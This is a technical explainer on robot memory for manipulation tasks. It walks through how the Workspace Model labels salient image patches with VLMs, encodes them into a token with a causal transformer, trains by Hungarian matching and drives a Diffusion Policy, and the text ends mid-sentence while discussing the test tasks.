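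A slow model that needs no demonstrations may well be the better choice for a job like this, where nothing moves while the robot waits. Dashora and colleagues focus on movements that must respond to a changing scene. They argue that frontier models are getting slower to answer as their reasoning improves, and propose using them during training rather than while the robot works. The argument is strongest for a task that a robot will repeat many times.

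### Computing while the arm moves

Software can also hide some of the delay without making the model faster. If the policy computes the next action chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one, the arm no longer has to pause. But the policy plans from the arm's position when the computation began, and the arm has moved by the time the new chunk is ready, so the first commands may pull it back or make it jerk.

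VLASH, a method for VLAs that Jiaming Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects for this by predicting the arm's position. The robot already knows which commands it will carry out during the computation. If each command $a$ is a small change in position and the computation lasts *d* steps, the arm's position $x$ at the end will be approximately

$$\hat{x}_{t+d} = x_t + \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} a_{t+i}$$

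The policy receives this predicted position with the current image and plans movements that start where the arm will be. During training, it receives images paired with slightly later positions so that it learns to use the combination.

This removes the pauses and the error in the arm's own position. But the plan is still based on an image taken when the computation started, so if someone moves a block in the meantime, the arm will reach for the block's old location. The arm also needs enough commands to last until the next plan is ready. In the simulated Workspace tests, a full chunk of commands lasts 0.8 seconds, which covers the Keyframe method's computation time of 0.2 seconds but not Gemini's 3 seconds or GPT-6 Astra's 18.

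A slow memory model can run separately from the policy, as in MemER, so the arm never waits for it. But the memory can then be out of date. If the VLM has not yet updated the memory to show that the robot is holding the mug, VLASH can keep the movement smooth, but the robot will still act as if the mug were in the machine.

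## How do the large models mark what the robot should remember?

A slow answer does no harm if no robot is waiting for it. Dashora and colleagues run both of their VLMs on the recorded demonstrations before they train anything. For every time step of a recording, this produces a short list of the pieces of image that the robot needs in order to choose its next action. They call the list the *salient set*:

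$$S_t = \{\,p_e : e \in E,\ e \le t\,\} \cup Q_t$$

Here $E$ contains the time steps at which something worth remembering happened. Each $p_e$ is an *event patch*, a small piece of the image from step $e$ that stays in the set until the recording ends. $Q_t$ contains the *transient patches*, which come from the current image and change with it. Qwen3-VL finds the times of the events, MolmoPoint finds the relevant places in the images, and a third network, DINOv3, turns each place into a list of numbers.

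### A question about a still image

People write a short description of each task and a yes-or-no question about its events. When the arm has to drop five cubes into a bowl and then press a button, the question is "Is the black gripper above the gray bowl?" A template adds to the question the task description, the number of the frame (a single image from the recording), and an instruction for the model to look only at that frame.

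The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes six sizes of the model, from 2 to 235 billion parameters, all of which take in text, images and video. Dashora and colleagues give their eight-billion-parameter version one still image at a time, although Shipps writes that one of the VLMs reviews videos.

This limits what people can usefully ask. The important fact is that a cube has landed in the bowl, but the cubes vanish when they land, so the question is about the gripper's position instead. That substitute works well only if the gripper never goes to the bowl empty. This is probably true of the simulated demonstrations, because a program with exact knowledge of the scene produced them, but it is less certain when a person steers a real arm.

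Sobol Mark and colleagues also give Gemini the previous image, so they can ask about changes. In their marshmallow task, they ask whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the red bowl. The rule for answering yes requires only that the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed in the previous image. An empty gripper can meet this rule, which may be why Gemini sometimes answered yes when the robot had dropped nothing.

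It isn't entirely clear how many frames Qwen3-VL labels. According to the Workspace paper's main text, the team queries it on every frame of every demonstration, but the appendix lists a sampling interval of four or five steps, depending on the task. The appendix is probably the better guide, since it gives a separate value for each task. The interval affects the number of queries more than the labels. For a 30-second simulated recording, querying every fifth frame would take 120 queries instead of 600 and shift the time of an event by only about a tenth of a second.

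### Many answers, one event

The gripper stays above the bowl for a while, so a single drop produces a run of positive answers. The team sorts the positive frames by time and starts a new group wherever the gap between consecutive frames exceeds a set minimum. For the cube task, the minimum is 20 steps, or one second. The middle frame of each group becomes the event.

Suppose that Qwen3-VL answers yes at these steps:

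$$100,\ 105,\ 115,\ 120,\ 125,\ 205,\ 210,\ 215$$

The large model's answer of no at step 110 is wrong, but the gap from 105 to 115 is only ten steps, so the first five frames still form one group. The gap from 125 to 205 is 80 steps, so a second group begins at 205. The middle frames of the two groups are 115 and 210, which gives one event for each drop.

Each task also has a maximum number of events, which is five for the cubes. If there are more groups than that, the team keeps the earliest ones.

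### Pointing to the bowl

MolmoPoint next receives each event frame with a request to point to the "gray bowl". To track the present scene, it also receives every second frame of the recording with a request to point to the "yellow block". It returns each object's position as a pair of pixel coordinates.

Most VLMs that can point do so by writing coordinates as text, so they have to learn a coordinate system. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, had their model select a piece of the image directly. The model computes a vector $q$ that represents what it is looking for and a vector $k_i$ for each piece *i* of the image. It then scores how well they match:

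$$s_i = \frac{k_i \cdot q}{\sqrt{512}}$$

The piece with the highest score measures 28 by 28 pixels. The model picks one of four smaller squares within it, then one of nine positions within that square, which makes the point accurate to about five pixels. It can also choose an option that means "no more points". Clark and colleagues found that without this option, the model produced far too many points nearly three times as often in a test on videos.

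Qwen3-VL can also point, but much less reliably. On a test with natural images, MolmoPoint had an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100, and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had 53.4. F1 falls when a model misses objects or points to the wrong place. This gap is a good reason to use a second model, though neither score comes from robot recordings.

Pointing is harder in the drawer task because MolmoPoint has to find "the drawer that the left robot gripper is opening", not just any drawer. In another test, it scored 76.9% on questions about spatial relations, compared with 83.6% for people. Clark and colleagues also noticed that it is sometimes off by one when it counts many similar objects. This should matter little for the cubes in the bowl, because the count comes from the number of events and MolmoPoint only has to find one bowl in each event frame.

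### What is in a patch?

A block's coordinates don't show which way it is turned, which may matter for grasping it. The team therefore replaces each point with a description of that part of the image, computed by DINOv3. Meta trained this network mainly on about 1.7 billion images from public Instagram posts, without human labels (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*). During training, the network had to produce matching descriptions for different crops of the same image and predict the descriptions of hidden parts from the visible ones.

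DINOv3 divides an image into a grid and outputs one vector, a *patch feature*, for each cell. *RAP* (2026), a paper on medical images, writes this as

$$\mathbf{F} = \text{DINO}(I) \in \mathbb{R}^{h \times w \times d}$$

where *h* and *w* are the numbers of rows and columns in the grid and *d* is the length of each vector. In the simulated Workspace tasks there are 49 patches, which corresponds to a grid of seven by seven, and each vector has 768 numbers.

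None of these numbers stands for "bowl" or "yellow". What makes them useful is that patches with similar content have similar vectors. Researchers usually measure this by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert\,\lVert q \rVert}$$

Siméoni and colleagues found that long training spoiled this property in large models, as unrelated parts of an image began to get similar vectors. They corrected this by penalising the network when the pattern of similarities between patches differed from that in an earlier version of the network. Dashora and colleagues use smaller versions that learned from the corrected large one. This consistency helps here because the patch showing the bowl should have much the same feature at the fifth drop as at the first.

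To get from a point to a patch, the team rescales the pixel coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and takes the cell that contains the point. If MolmoPoint marks a block 62% of the way across the image and 40% of the way down, then

$$\text{column} = \lfloor 7 \times 0.62 \rfloor + 1 = 5, \qquad \text{row} = \lfloor 7 \times 0.40 \rfloor + 1 = 3$$

and the feature of that cell enters the salient set. Each cell is a seventh of the image wide, so this step discards much of MolmoPoint's accuracy. Any finer detail about the block's position has to come from the 768 numbers, which also reflect the surroundings of the patch and its place in the image.

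For the real arm, the team used a larger version of DINOv3, with 86 million parameters instead of 29 million, and a finer grid of 196 patches. The larger version needs about nine times as much computation per image. This extra computation recurs in every attempt, because DINOv3 also processes the camera images while the robot works.

### The set after zero, one and five cubes

In the cube task, the salient set grows by one patch with every drop:

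| Cubes dropped | Event patches | Transient patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The yellow block now on the table | 1 |
| 1 | The bowl at the first drop | The yellow block now on the table | 2 |
| 5 | The bowl at each of the five drops | The yellow block now on the table, if there is one | 5 or 6 |

The table assumes that MolmoPoint marks one block at a time. The simulator puts new blocks in random places as the old ones vanish, so the transient patch has to move to each new one. While the gripper carries a block, MolmoPoint's text prompt is still only "yellow block", and the patch moves with the block across the image.

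All the event patches show the same bowl in the same place, so the set for five cubes differs from the set for four mainly in having one more patch. The number five itself doesn't appear in the set. The Workspace Model learns to produce a token from which another network can rebuild the set. That network has eight slots, each of which can hold one patch, so five drops leave three slots for the current scene.

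Neither request to MolmoPoint mentions the button that the robot must press at the end. The salient set indicates when to press the button but doesn't directly give its position. Since the policy receives no camera images, it can find the button only if the button is always in much the same place or if the token retains the button's position without being specifically trained to.

### Labelling after the event

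The Keyframe method has to detect events during the task, before the later answers are available, and it counts every change from no to yes as an event. With the example answers above, this rule finds events at steps 100, 115 and 205. The wrong answer at step 110 makes the method count three drops instead of two, and a robot that relied on this count would press the button one cube too early.

Dashora and colleagues tried to prevent this in their version of the Keyframe method by pausing detection after each event. The pause is 30 steps in the cube task, which would skip the false event at step 115. But someone has to choose the length for each task. If the pause is too short, flickering answers still create extra events, and if it is too long, the system may miss a real one. They used 300 steps (six seconds) for the real arm and 1,300 steps (65 seconds) for the drawer task, which has only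 one event to find.

The middle of a group is also a steadier marker than its start. If Qwen3-VL had missed the gripper's arrival and answered no at steps 100 and 105, the start of the first group would move 15 steps, from 100 to 115, but its middle would move only five, from 115 to 120.

A working robot would have to wait to use the same grouping rule. It could not determine that the first group had ended until step 145, after a full second without another yes. The event at step 115 would therefore enter its memory a second and a half late, even if the VLM answered instantly. A complete recording avoids this delay because the later answers are already available.

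When the team ran Qwen3-VL on every frame of a recording from the real arm, its answers flickered between yes and no so often that the no-to-yes rule would have found a different number of events from one attempt to the next. A better VLM would flicker less, but Dashora and colleagues note that it would still need carefully worded queries at well-chosen intervals. They cite the steadier labels as one reason the Workspace Model did better than the Keyframe method.

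Grouping repairs a missing yes within a group, but it doesn't remove a false yes far from any other yes, since a single frame can form a group. The limit on the number of events can make this worse. If a false event comes first in a recording with five drops, the team's rule keeps the false event and the first four drops and discards the fifth drop.

The real arm had a similar problem. Some recordings contained false detections near the beginning, so the team removed every event before step 30, which is the first 0.6 seconds. This fix is reasonable because the arm could hardly have delivered a cube by then, but a person had to inspect the labels and notice the errors.

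### Who decides what matters?

Dashora and colleagues describe the salient set as the information that a VLM judges necessary for the next action. In their experiments, people had made most of that judgement before either VLM received an image. They wrote the question, named the objects and set the maximum number of events for each task:

| Task | Question, in short | Marked at the event | Marked throughout | Maximum events |
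|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop five cubes into a bowl | Is the gripper above the bowl? | Bowl | Yellow block | 5 |
| Open the drawer that holds the cube | Is the first arm holding the block near an open drawer? | The drawer it is opening | Yellow block | 1 |
| Lift an unbalanced bar so that it stays level | Is the gripper lifting the bar by its middle, just above the table? | Bar | Bar | 1 |
| Divide cubes between two tall boxes (real arm) | Is the gripper above the box? | Gripper | Black cubes | 4 |

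These choices require a good understanding of the tasks. In the third task, the arm has two attempts to lift a bar whose centre of mass is in one of three places. The first lift, from the middle, makes the bar tilt, which shows where to grip it the second time. Whoever wrote the question already knew that the first lift was the informative moment and that the bar was what to look at, so Qwen3-VL only had to recognise the moment when it came.

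The choice of object can matter a lot, as in the last task. The robot needs to remember which box each cube went into, but the two boxes may look alike, so a model asked to point to "the box" could point to either one or both. The gripper is above the box that receives the cube, so its position in the image identifies the right one.

The real-arm experiment relied even more on people. The team fixed the transient patches at the black cubes' starting positions instead of having MolmoPoint track the cubes. A fixed patch can still be informative, because its feature comes from the current image and changes when the cube is gone. But this works only if the cubes start in known positions, as they did in all four arrangements the team used. The only test outside simulation therefore did not show whether a VLM could track objects in the present scene.

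In simulation, the program that produced the demonstrations had access to the position of every object, so it could presumably have supplied exact labels without a VLM. The simulated tests help check whether labels from images are good enough. For real recordings, the alternative is for a person to go through the video by hand, which is much more work than supplying one question and two object names per task.

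Writing a separate prompt for each task would be a lot of work if a robot had to learn hundreds of tasks. Sobol Mark and colleagues also wrote one for each task, but they think the descriptions of events are simple enough for a language model to write. That would automate the choice of what to remember. This choice is harder to check than whether a gripper is above a bowl, because a model could answer a poorly chosen question correctly on every frame and still leave out what the robot needs.

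Dashora and colleagues acknowledge that a VLM may not identify which parts of an image matter for controlling an arm. They suggest connecting the labels to the task through *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot practises and receives a reward for success. The robot's success or failure would then be evidence of whether the memory held the right things. Unlike learning from demonstrations, however, this would require the robot to practise.

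## How is the Workspace Model trained, and how does the robot act on it?

The salient sets exist only for finished recordings, so a robot in the middle of a task has none. Dashora and colleagues therefore train a small network, the *encoder*, to condense everything observed so far into one vector, the workspace token, that carries the same information as a salient set. A second network, the *decoder*, has to rebuild the salient set from the token alone, and its errors show what the token is missing.

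### Three inputs per time step

At time step *t*, the robot has a camera image and a reading of its joints. DINOv3, the network that describes the patches in the salient set, first turns the image into patch features (49 vectors in the simulated tasks). Training does not change DINOv3's parameters.

A *pooling* layer then merges the 49 vectors into one. It scores each patch against a learned pattern, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the patch vectors. It does this four times in parallel, with different weights, and joins the results.

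Summing the patch features discards their order, but the pooled vector can still show where an object is because, as Dashora and colleagues note, DINOv3's features encode each patch's position in the image as well as its content. If they encoded only content, a yellow block on the left of the table would give the same sum as one on the right.

A small network converts the joint reading into another vector of the same length. The team then adds a placeholder, which starts as random numbers and contains nothing about the scene. The encoder produces one output for every input, and the output in the placeholder's position is the workspace token:

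$$(\bar I_1, \bar x_1, z_1),\ \dots,\ (\bar I_t, \bar x_t, z_t)\ \xrightarrow{\ f_\phi\ }\ w_1,\ \dots,\ w_t$$

Here $\bar I$ is the pooled image, $\bar x$ the converted joint reading, $z$ the placeholder, $f_\phi$ the encoder and $w$ the workspace token.

Pooling greatly reduces the number of comparisons the encoder makes. A 30-second simulated recording has 600 time steps and 1,800 inputs. If the encoder received all 49 patches separately, it would have 30,600 inputs and make 289 times as many comparisons, because it compares inputs in pairs. The drawback is that pooling compresses each image without any information about the past. If a detail could matter because of something that happened earlier, the pooling layer has to keep it in every image.

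### Attention restricted to the past

The encoder is a *transformer*, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. Its central operation is *attention*, which lets each position in a sequence collect information from the others. Every input produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of one position with the keys of the other positions, and the better a key matches, the more of its value goes into the result:

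$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of positions. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, nearly all the weight could fall on one position early in training, which slows learning.

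*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes attention as a memory that the network searches by content. The weights show which addresses match the request, and the output is a weighted average of what they hold. In the drawer task, the placeholder's query at step 500 could match the keys from when the drawer was open, hundreds of steps earlier. The number of steps between them doesn't affect the calculation. In a recurrent network, an older design, the same information would have to survive every step in between.

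One weighted average can blur together information that the network needs to keep separate, so transformers run several attention operations, called *heads*, in parallel. The Workspace encoder has four. One head could in principle collect information about the open drawer while another collects the arm's current position, but nobody assigns these roles, and the heads may learn a different split during training.

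The remaining term, $M$, is the *causal mask*. It adds 0 to the score of every position up to and including the current one, and $-\infty$ to the score of every later one. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, later positions get no weight. The placeholder comes last in its time step, so it can use that step's image and joint reading.

Without the mask, the token for the moment when the arm must choose a drawer could draw on images from a second later, when the arm in the recording is already pulling the right handle. The decoder would then rebuild the salient set almost perfectly in training, but the token would fail on a working robot, which has no images from the future. The mask also reduces the computation needed for training, because a single pass through a recording yields the tokens for all its time steps, and each token is trained against its own salient set.

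Attention by itself takes no account of order. The team adds a learned code to every input that marks it as an image, a joint reading or a placeholder, and a fixed code for the time step, built from waves of different lengths:

$$PE_{t,2i} = \sin\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{t,2i+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the vectors and *i* indexes the pairs of entries in the code. Vaswani and colleagues chose these waves partly because they might work for sequences longer than any in training, and a robot's slow attempt could well produce such a sequence.

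The encoder could also estimate the number of cubes in the bowl partly from the time code, because a program with regular habits produced the cube demonstrations and the count probably rises at a fairly steady rate. The training objective doesn't prevent this, and testing the encoder on held-back demonstrations wouldn't reveal it, because they have the same rhythm. A robot that misses a grasp and has to try again would fall behind that rhythm, so the estimate could be wrong. Sobol Mark and colleagues' keypad network, which counted well in demonstrations but badly in the robot's own attempts, shows that this kind of failure can happen. However, the Workspace Model's success suggests that it doesn't rely heavily on the time code to count.

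For the real arm and the cubes in the bowl, the encoder has two layers and vectors of 768 numbers. For the drawers and the unbalanced bar, it has three layers and vectors of 512. Each layer has attention followed by a small network that processes every position separately and is twice as wide inside. If *d* is the length of the vectors, a standard layer like this has four attention matrices with $d^2$ parameters each and two other matrices with $2d^2$ each, or $8d^2$ in all. By that count, the two-layer encoder has about 9.4 million parameters and the three-layer one about 6.3 million, roughly a thousandth of either VLM. Both are smaller than the DINOv3 network that supplies their patch features.

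### Rebuilding the set from one vector

Nobody can write down the correct workspace token for a given moment, so the team has nothing to compare the encoder's output with directly. The decoder supplies an indirect test. It receives the token and outputs eight *slots*:

$$g_\psi(w_t) = \{(\hat p_{t;j},\ \beta_{t;j})\}_{j=1}^{8}$$

In slot *j*, $\hat p_{t;j}$ is a predicted patch feature of 768 numbers and $\beta_{t;j}$ is the *occupancy*, the predicted probability that the slot holds a patch. The decoder needs the occupancies because the salient set grows during the task. For example, when the set contains one event patch and one transient patch, six of the eight slots should be empty.

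The decoder is also a transformer, with two layers and four heads. Each slot starts from its own learned query and attends to the token. Because there is only one token, softmax always gives it a weight of 1, so every slot receives the same vector. The slots can produce different patches only because their starting queries differ and the later layers process each combination of query and vector differently.

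If the token contains no information about which drawer the first arm used, the decoder's best prediction is the average of all three drawers' features, which matches none of them. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, and the error can fall further only if the encoder starts to include that information in the token.

Training scores the token only on the patches that the VLMs marked. By contrast, a conventional image-compression network learns to rebuild its own input, which would fill the token with table texture and shadows. The team also tried other reconstruction targets, which gave worse results on average.

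Late in the cube task, one token of 768 numbers summarizes five event patches and one transient patch, which together contain 4,608. This is easier than it sounds because all five event patches show nearly the same bowl in the same place, so the token needs little more than a description of one bowl, a count and a description of the current block. None of the tests required the token to preserve eight quite different things, so they provide little evidence of how much it could hold.

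### Which slot belongs to which patch?

To measure the decoder's error, the team has to decide which predicted patch to compare with which real one. The salient set has no inherent order, so the simplest method, comparing slot 1 with the first patch on the list, slot 2 with the second, and so on, can penalize a correct prediction. For example, if the set contains the patches (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the decoder predicts them in the opposite order, this method gives a squared error of 4 instead of 0. Sorting the events by time would solve only part of the problem, because several objects in the current image have no natural sequence.

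Object detection poses the same problem, because a network has to list everything in a photograph, with a label and a box for each object. Most earlier detectors proposed many overlapping boxes and used a separate procedure to delete the near-duplicates. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with DETR, a system that makes a fixed number of predictions at once. During training, each real object is paired with exactly one prediction, and the remaining predictions have to output "no object". If two predictions describe the same dog, only one can be paired with it and the other counts as wrong, so the network learns to avoid duplicates.

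Carion and colleagues trained DETR on about 118,000 photographs with seven objects each on average. Overall, it performed about as well as Faster R-CNN, a detector researchers had refined for years, but it did better on large objects and worse on small ones. Dashora and colleagues keep the scheme but replace the boxes and labels with patch features, and "no object" with a low occupancy.

To find the pairs, they first calculate the cost of assigning slot *j* to patch *i*:

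$$c_t(i,j) = y(i)\,\lVert p_{t;i} - \hat p_{t;j} \rVert^2 + \lambda_0\,\text{CE}(\beta_{t;j};\, y(i))$$

The real patches have the numbers 1, 2 and so on, and *i* = 0 stands for "empty". The indicator $y(i)$ is 1 for a real patch and 0 for "empty", so an empty slot pays nothing for its predicted feature. The weight $\lambda_0$ controls how much occupancy matters. CE is the *cross-entropy*, a standard penalty for predicted probabilities:

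$$\text{CE}(\beta;\,1) = -\ln \beta, \qquad \text{CE}(\beta;\,0) = -\ln(1-\beta)$$

A slot that predicts an occupancy of 0.9 pays 0.105 if it receives a patch and 2.303 if it does not.

The best *matching*, written $\sigma_t$, assigns each slot to a patch or to "empty" so that the total cost is as low as possible. Two slots cannot share a patch, but any number can be empty. DETR also requires every real object to have a slot, and the same rule is important here. If patches could go unmatched, an untrained decoder, whose predictions are all poor, could get the lowest cost by leaving every slot empty and might never learn anything else.

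With eight slots and six patches there are 20,160 possible matchings. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one with the lowest total cost without trying them all. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn published it in 1955 for problems such as assigning workers to jobs, and named it after two Hungarian mathematicians whose work he built on. Every complete assignment uses exactly one entry from each row of the table of costs, so subtracting the same amount from every entry in a row lowers every assignment's total by that amount and doesn't change which total is lowest. The same is true of columns. The algorithm adjusts rows and columns until it can make a complete assignment using only zeros.

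### A worked example

Take features of only two numbers instead of 768, and let the salient set contain the patches (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decoder has three slots, and the weight $\lambda_0$ on occupancy is 1. The costs are as follows:

| Slot | Patch (1, 0) | Patch (0, 1) | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts (0.9, 0.1), occupancy 0.9 | 0.125 | 1.725 | 2.303 |
| 2: predicts (0.2, 0.8), occupancy 0.8 | 1.503 | 0.303 | 1.609 |
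| 3: predicts (0.5, 0.5), occupancy 0.1 | 2.803 | 2.803 | 0.105 |

The top left entry, for instance, is the squared error $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ plus the penalty $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. Subtracting the smallest number in each row leaves zeros at slot 1 with (1, 0), slot 2 with (0, 1) and slot 3 with "empty". These three matches don't conflict, so the algorithm finishes after one step. The total cost is about 0.53. Swapping the patches between slots 1 and 2 would raise it to about 3.33.

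Once the matching is known, the team calculates two losses:

$$L_{\text{feature}}(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{j:\ \sigma_t(j)\neq 0} \lVert p_{t;\sigma_t(j)} - \hat p_{t;j} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{occupancy}}(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{CE}\big(\beta_{t;j};\, y(\sigma_t(j))\big)$$

Here $|S_t|$ is the number of patches in the salient set, *m* is the number of slots, and $\sigma_t(j)$ is the patch assigned to slot *j*. The first sum covers only the slots that receive a patch. In the example, the feature loss is (0.02 + 0.08)/2 = 0.05. The occupancy loss is the average of the three penalties, (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.105)/3, or about 0.145.

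The total adds up these losses over all *T* time steps of a recording and averages over the *N* recordings:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{recordings}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\lambda_1 L_{\text{feature}}(t) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{occupancy}}(t)\big)$$

With both weights at 1, the time step in the example contributes about 0.195. Training then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the total, while keeping the matching fixed. Slot 1 moves closer to (1, 0) and its occupancy rises. Slot 3's occupancy falls, but its predicted feature isn't corrected, because an empty slot's feature can have any value.

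The occupancy weight $\lambda_2$ is 1 for the cubes in the bowl and 0.01 for the other three tasks. A likely reason is that the patches of the bowl are nearly identical, so the count can be read only from the number of occupied slots, and a wrong occupancy means a wrong count. That can't be the whole explanation, because the real arm also has to keep track of how many cubes it has delivered, and its model uses 0.01. The feature weight $\lambda_1$ is 2 for the drawers and the bar and 1 for the other two tasks. The team's settings also include a weight on the feature term of the matching cost, though the printed formula omits it. This weight is 0.5 for the cubes in the bowl and 1 for the other tasks.

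Matching can make training unstable. While the predictions are still poor, a small change in them can pair a slot with a different object from one training step to the next, so the slot's target keeps changing. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) lists this among DETR's problems and describes a later variant, DN-DETR, that reduces it. The problem is probably smaller for the Workspace decoder because it has only a few patches to match, and in the cube task it hardly matters if two slots swap pictures of the bowl.

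Dashora and colleagues use logarithms of probabilities in their matching cost, so the cost can grow without limit as a probability approaches 0. Carion and colleagues used the plain probability, which can change the cost of a pair by at most 1, and found that it worked better. With logarithms, a slot with a very high occupancy tends to keep its patch even when an apparently empty slot contains a closer match. This should also make switching rarer, but it could slow the correction of a slot that is confidently wrong.

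### From tokens to movements

Training the encoder and decoder takes from 5,000 steps for the cubes in the bowl to 25,000 for the real arm. The team used only one random starting point, so the results don't show how much the memory's quality varies between training runs.

With the encoder frozen and the decoder discarded, the Diffusion Policy then learns from the tokens for 500,000 steps. At each time step it receives the two latest tokens and the two latest joint readings, and it learns the run of movements that followed in the demonstration:

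$$(w_{t-1},\ w_t,\ x_{t-1},\ x_t)\ \xrightarrow{\ \pi_\theta\ }\ A_t$$

Here $w$ is the tokens, $x$ the joint readings, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $A_t$ the sequence of movements. A gap of one time step between the two tokens is enough because each token already summarises the whole attempt, so the pair only has to add what is changing at the moment.

The policy receives the joint readings directly even though they also go into the encoder. The salient set contains only pieces of images, so the encoder's training doesn't require the token to preserve the arm's exact position, which the policy needs for precise movements.

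The original system, *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), trained the image-processing network together with the policy, so that errors in the movements also improved the way the system processed images. Dashora and colleagues give up this benefit so that the salient sets determine what the memory contains. The policy can still learn which parts of the token to use, and it can adapt to the token's imperfections because it trains on the encoder's real outputs. However, the encoder has already learned from four fifths of these recordings, so their tokens may be slightly cleaner than the ones it produces in a new attempt.

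The policy's own network is a convolutional one, which slides small filters along the run of commands. The tokens and joint readings steer it by rescaling and shifting its internal values:

$$h' = a(O_t)\,h + b(O_t)$$

Here *h* is an internal value, $O_t$ is the pair of tokens with the joint readings, and *a* and *b* are numbers that a small learned network calculates from $O_t$. Chi and colleagues recommended this convolutional version as the first choice for a new task because it needs little tuning, although it does poorly when commands change quickly and sharply.

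When the robot is working, the policy removes the noise from its random starting point by repeating one update:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

$A_t^k$ is the sequence of commands at noise level *k*, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in it. A fixed schedule sets $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$, which control how much of the estimate the policy subtracts and how much fresh noise it adds. Every update uses the observation, but the policy needs to process it only once, so a slow image network would not have to run again for each update. Chi and colleagues also showed that a policy trained with 100 noise levels can work with only ten updates, which reduced the delay to a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card.

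### What runs on the robot

Most of what the team needed for training is absent from the working robot:

| Component | Training the memory | Training the policy | Robot at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL and MolmoPoint | Supply labels beforehand | Absent | Absent |
| DINOv3 | Runs, unchanged | Runs, unchanged | Runs |
| Pooling layer and encoder | Learn | Run, unchanged | Run |
| Decoder | Learns | Absent | Absent |
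| Diffusion Policy | Absent | Learns | Runs |

In the simulated tasks, eight new observations arrive while the arm carries out eight commands. When the next plan is due, DINOv3 processes the eight images in one batch, which is faster than processing them one by one. The encoder adds the resulting 24 inputs to its sequence, and the policy plans the next action chunk from the last two tokens.

Because of the causal mask, a new observation cannot change what the encoder has calculated for earlier ones. The encoder can therefore store their keys and values in a *KV cache* and calculate only those for the new observation. After 30 seconds of a simulated task, the cache would hold about 5.5 million numbers, or 11 megabytes at 16 bits each. This memory is much larger than the token the encoder passes on, and it grows as the task goes on.

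Language models use the same kind of cache, which can become very large. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) note that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. They train a much smaller cache, a *Cartridge*, to replace the text. The language model generates questions and answers about the text, and training adjusts the Cartridge until the model responds as if it had the text itself. This matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory.

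Dashora and colleagues describe their token as a form of memory similar to a Cartridge, since both methods do the compute-intensive compression in advance. But a Cartridge stores one text, and each new text requires more training, which takes about half an hour on eight H100 processors for a model with eight billion parameters. A Workspace Model instead learns to compress a kind of task and then produces new tokens in every attempt without further training.

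Later experiments show that a Cartridge can work poorly outside the conditions it was trained in. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate Cartridge for each of 20 patients' records. The language model answered 73.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly with only the relevant Cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, where guessing would give 20%. Training the Cartridges together raised the 26.0% to 77.8%. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found that a Cartridge also worsens answers to questions unrelated to its text, and that making just 1% of the training material unrelated helps. The Workspace demonstrations contain little besides the task itself, so a person reaching across the table might disturb the token in ways that the tests did not reveal.

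### A harness without text

Dashora and colleagues call the Workspace Model an example of a *latent harness*. A harness is the software around a language model that lets it act as an agent. It chooses what goes into the model's input, stores notes, and runs the programs and tools the model calls. In systems that keep a VLM running beside the robot, the harness's work includes selecting old images. The Workspace Model does this part with vectors instead of text or images.

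So far, the Workspace Model only decides what to keep from the past. Agents built on frontier models also plan, write programs and choose tools, and the Workspace experiments do not test whether a small network could do any of this. Using a latent vector also makes it harder to change what the robot keeps track of. If someone asks a frontier-model agent halfway through a task to count red cubes instead of yellow ones, it can start a new note, but a Workspace Model trained only on yellow cubes would need new labels and more training.

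## How often did the robots succeed, and how fast did they react?

Dashora and colleagues tested the Workspace Model on four tasks, all using a Franka Research 3 arm. CubeDrop, DrawerRecall and BalanceBar run in the robot simulator ManiSkill3, and HalfAndHalf uses a real arm. The team had 272 demonstrations for each simulated task and 300 for HalfAndHalf. They tested every system 100 times on each simulated task and 20 times on HalfAndHalf.

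### What the robot has to remember

CubeDrop tests counting. The robot succeeds only if it presses a green button when exactly five cubes are in the bowl. If it presses the button one cube early, the attempt fails even if every grasp was perfect. The robot also needs accurate information about the current scene, because the cubes appear in random places. The task is a longer version of one by Sobol Mark and colleagues, in which a simulated robot had to put two lemons in a red bowl and then press a button.

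A policy that can't count has little chance of success. Suppose that it faces six decisions that look alike, and that in the demonstrations five of them lead to another cube and one leads to the button. A perfect imitator without memory would press the button with probability 1/6 each time. The probability that it fetches five cubes and then presses is

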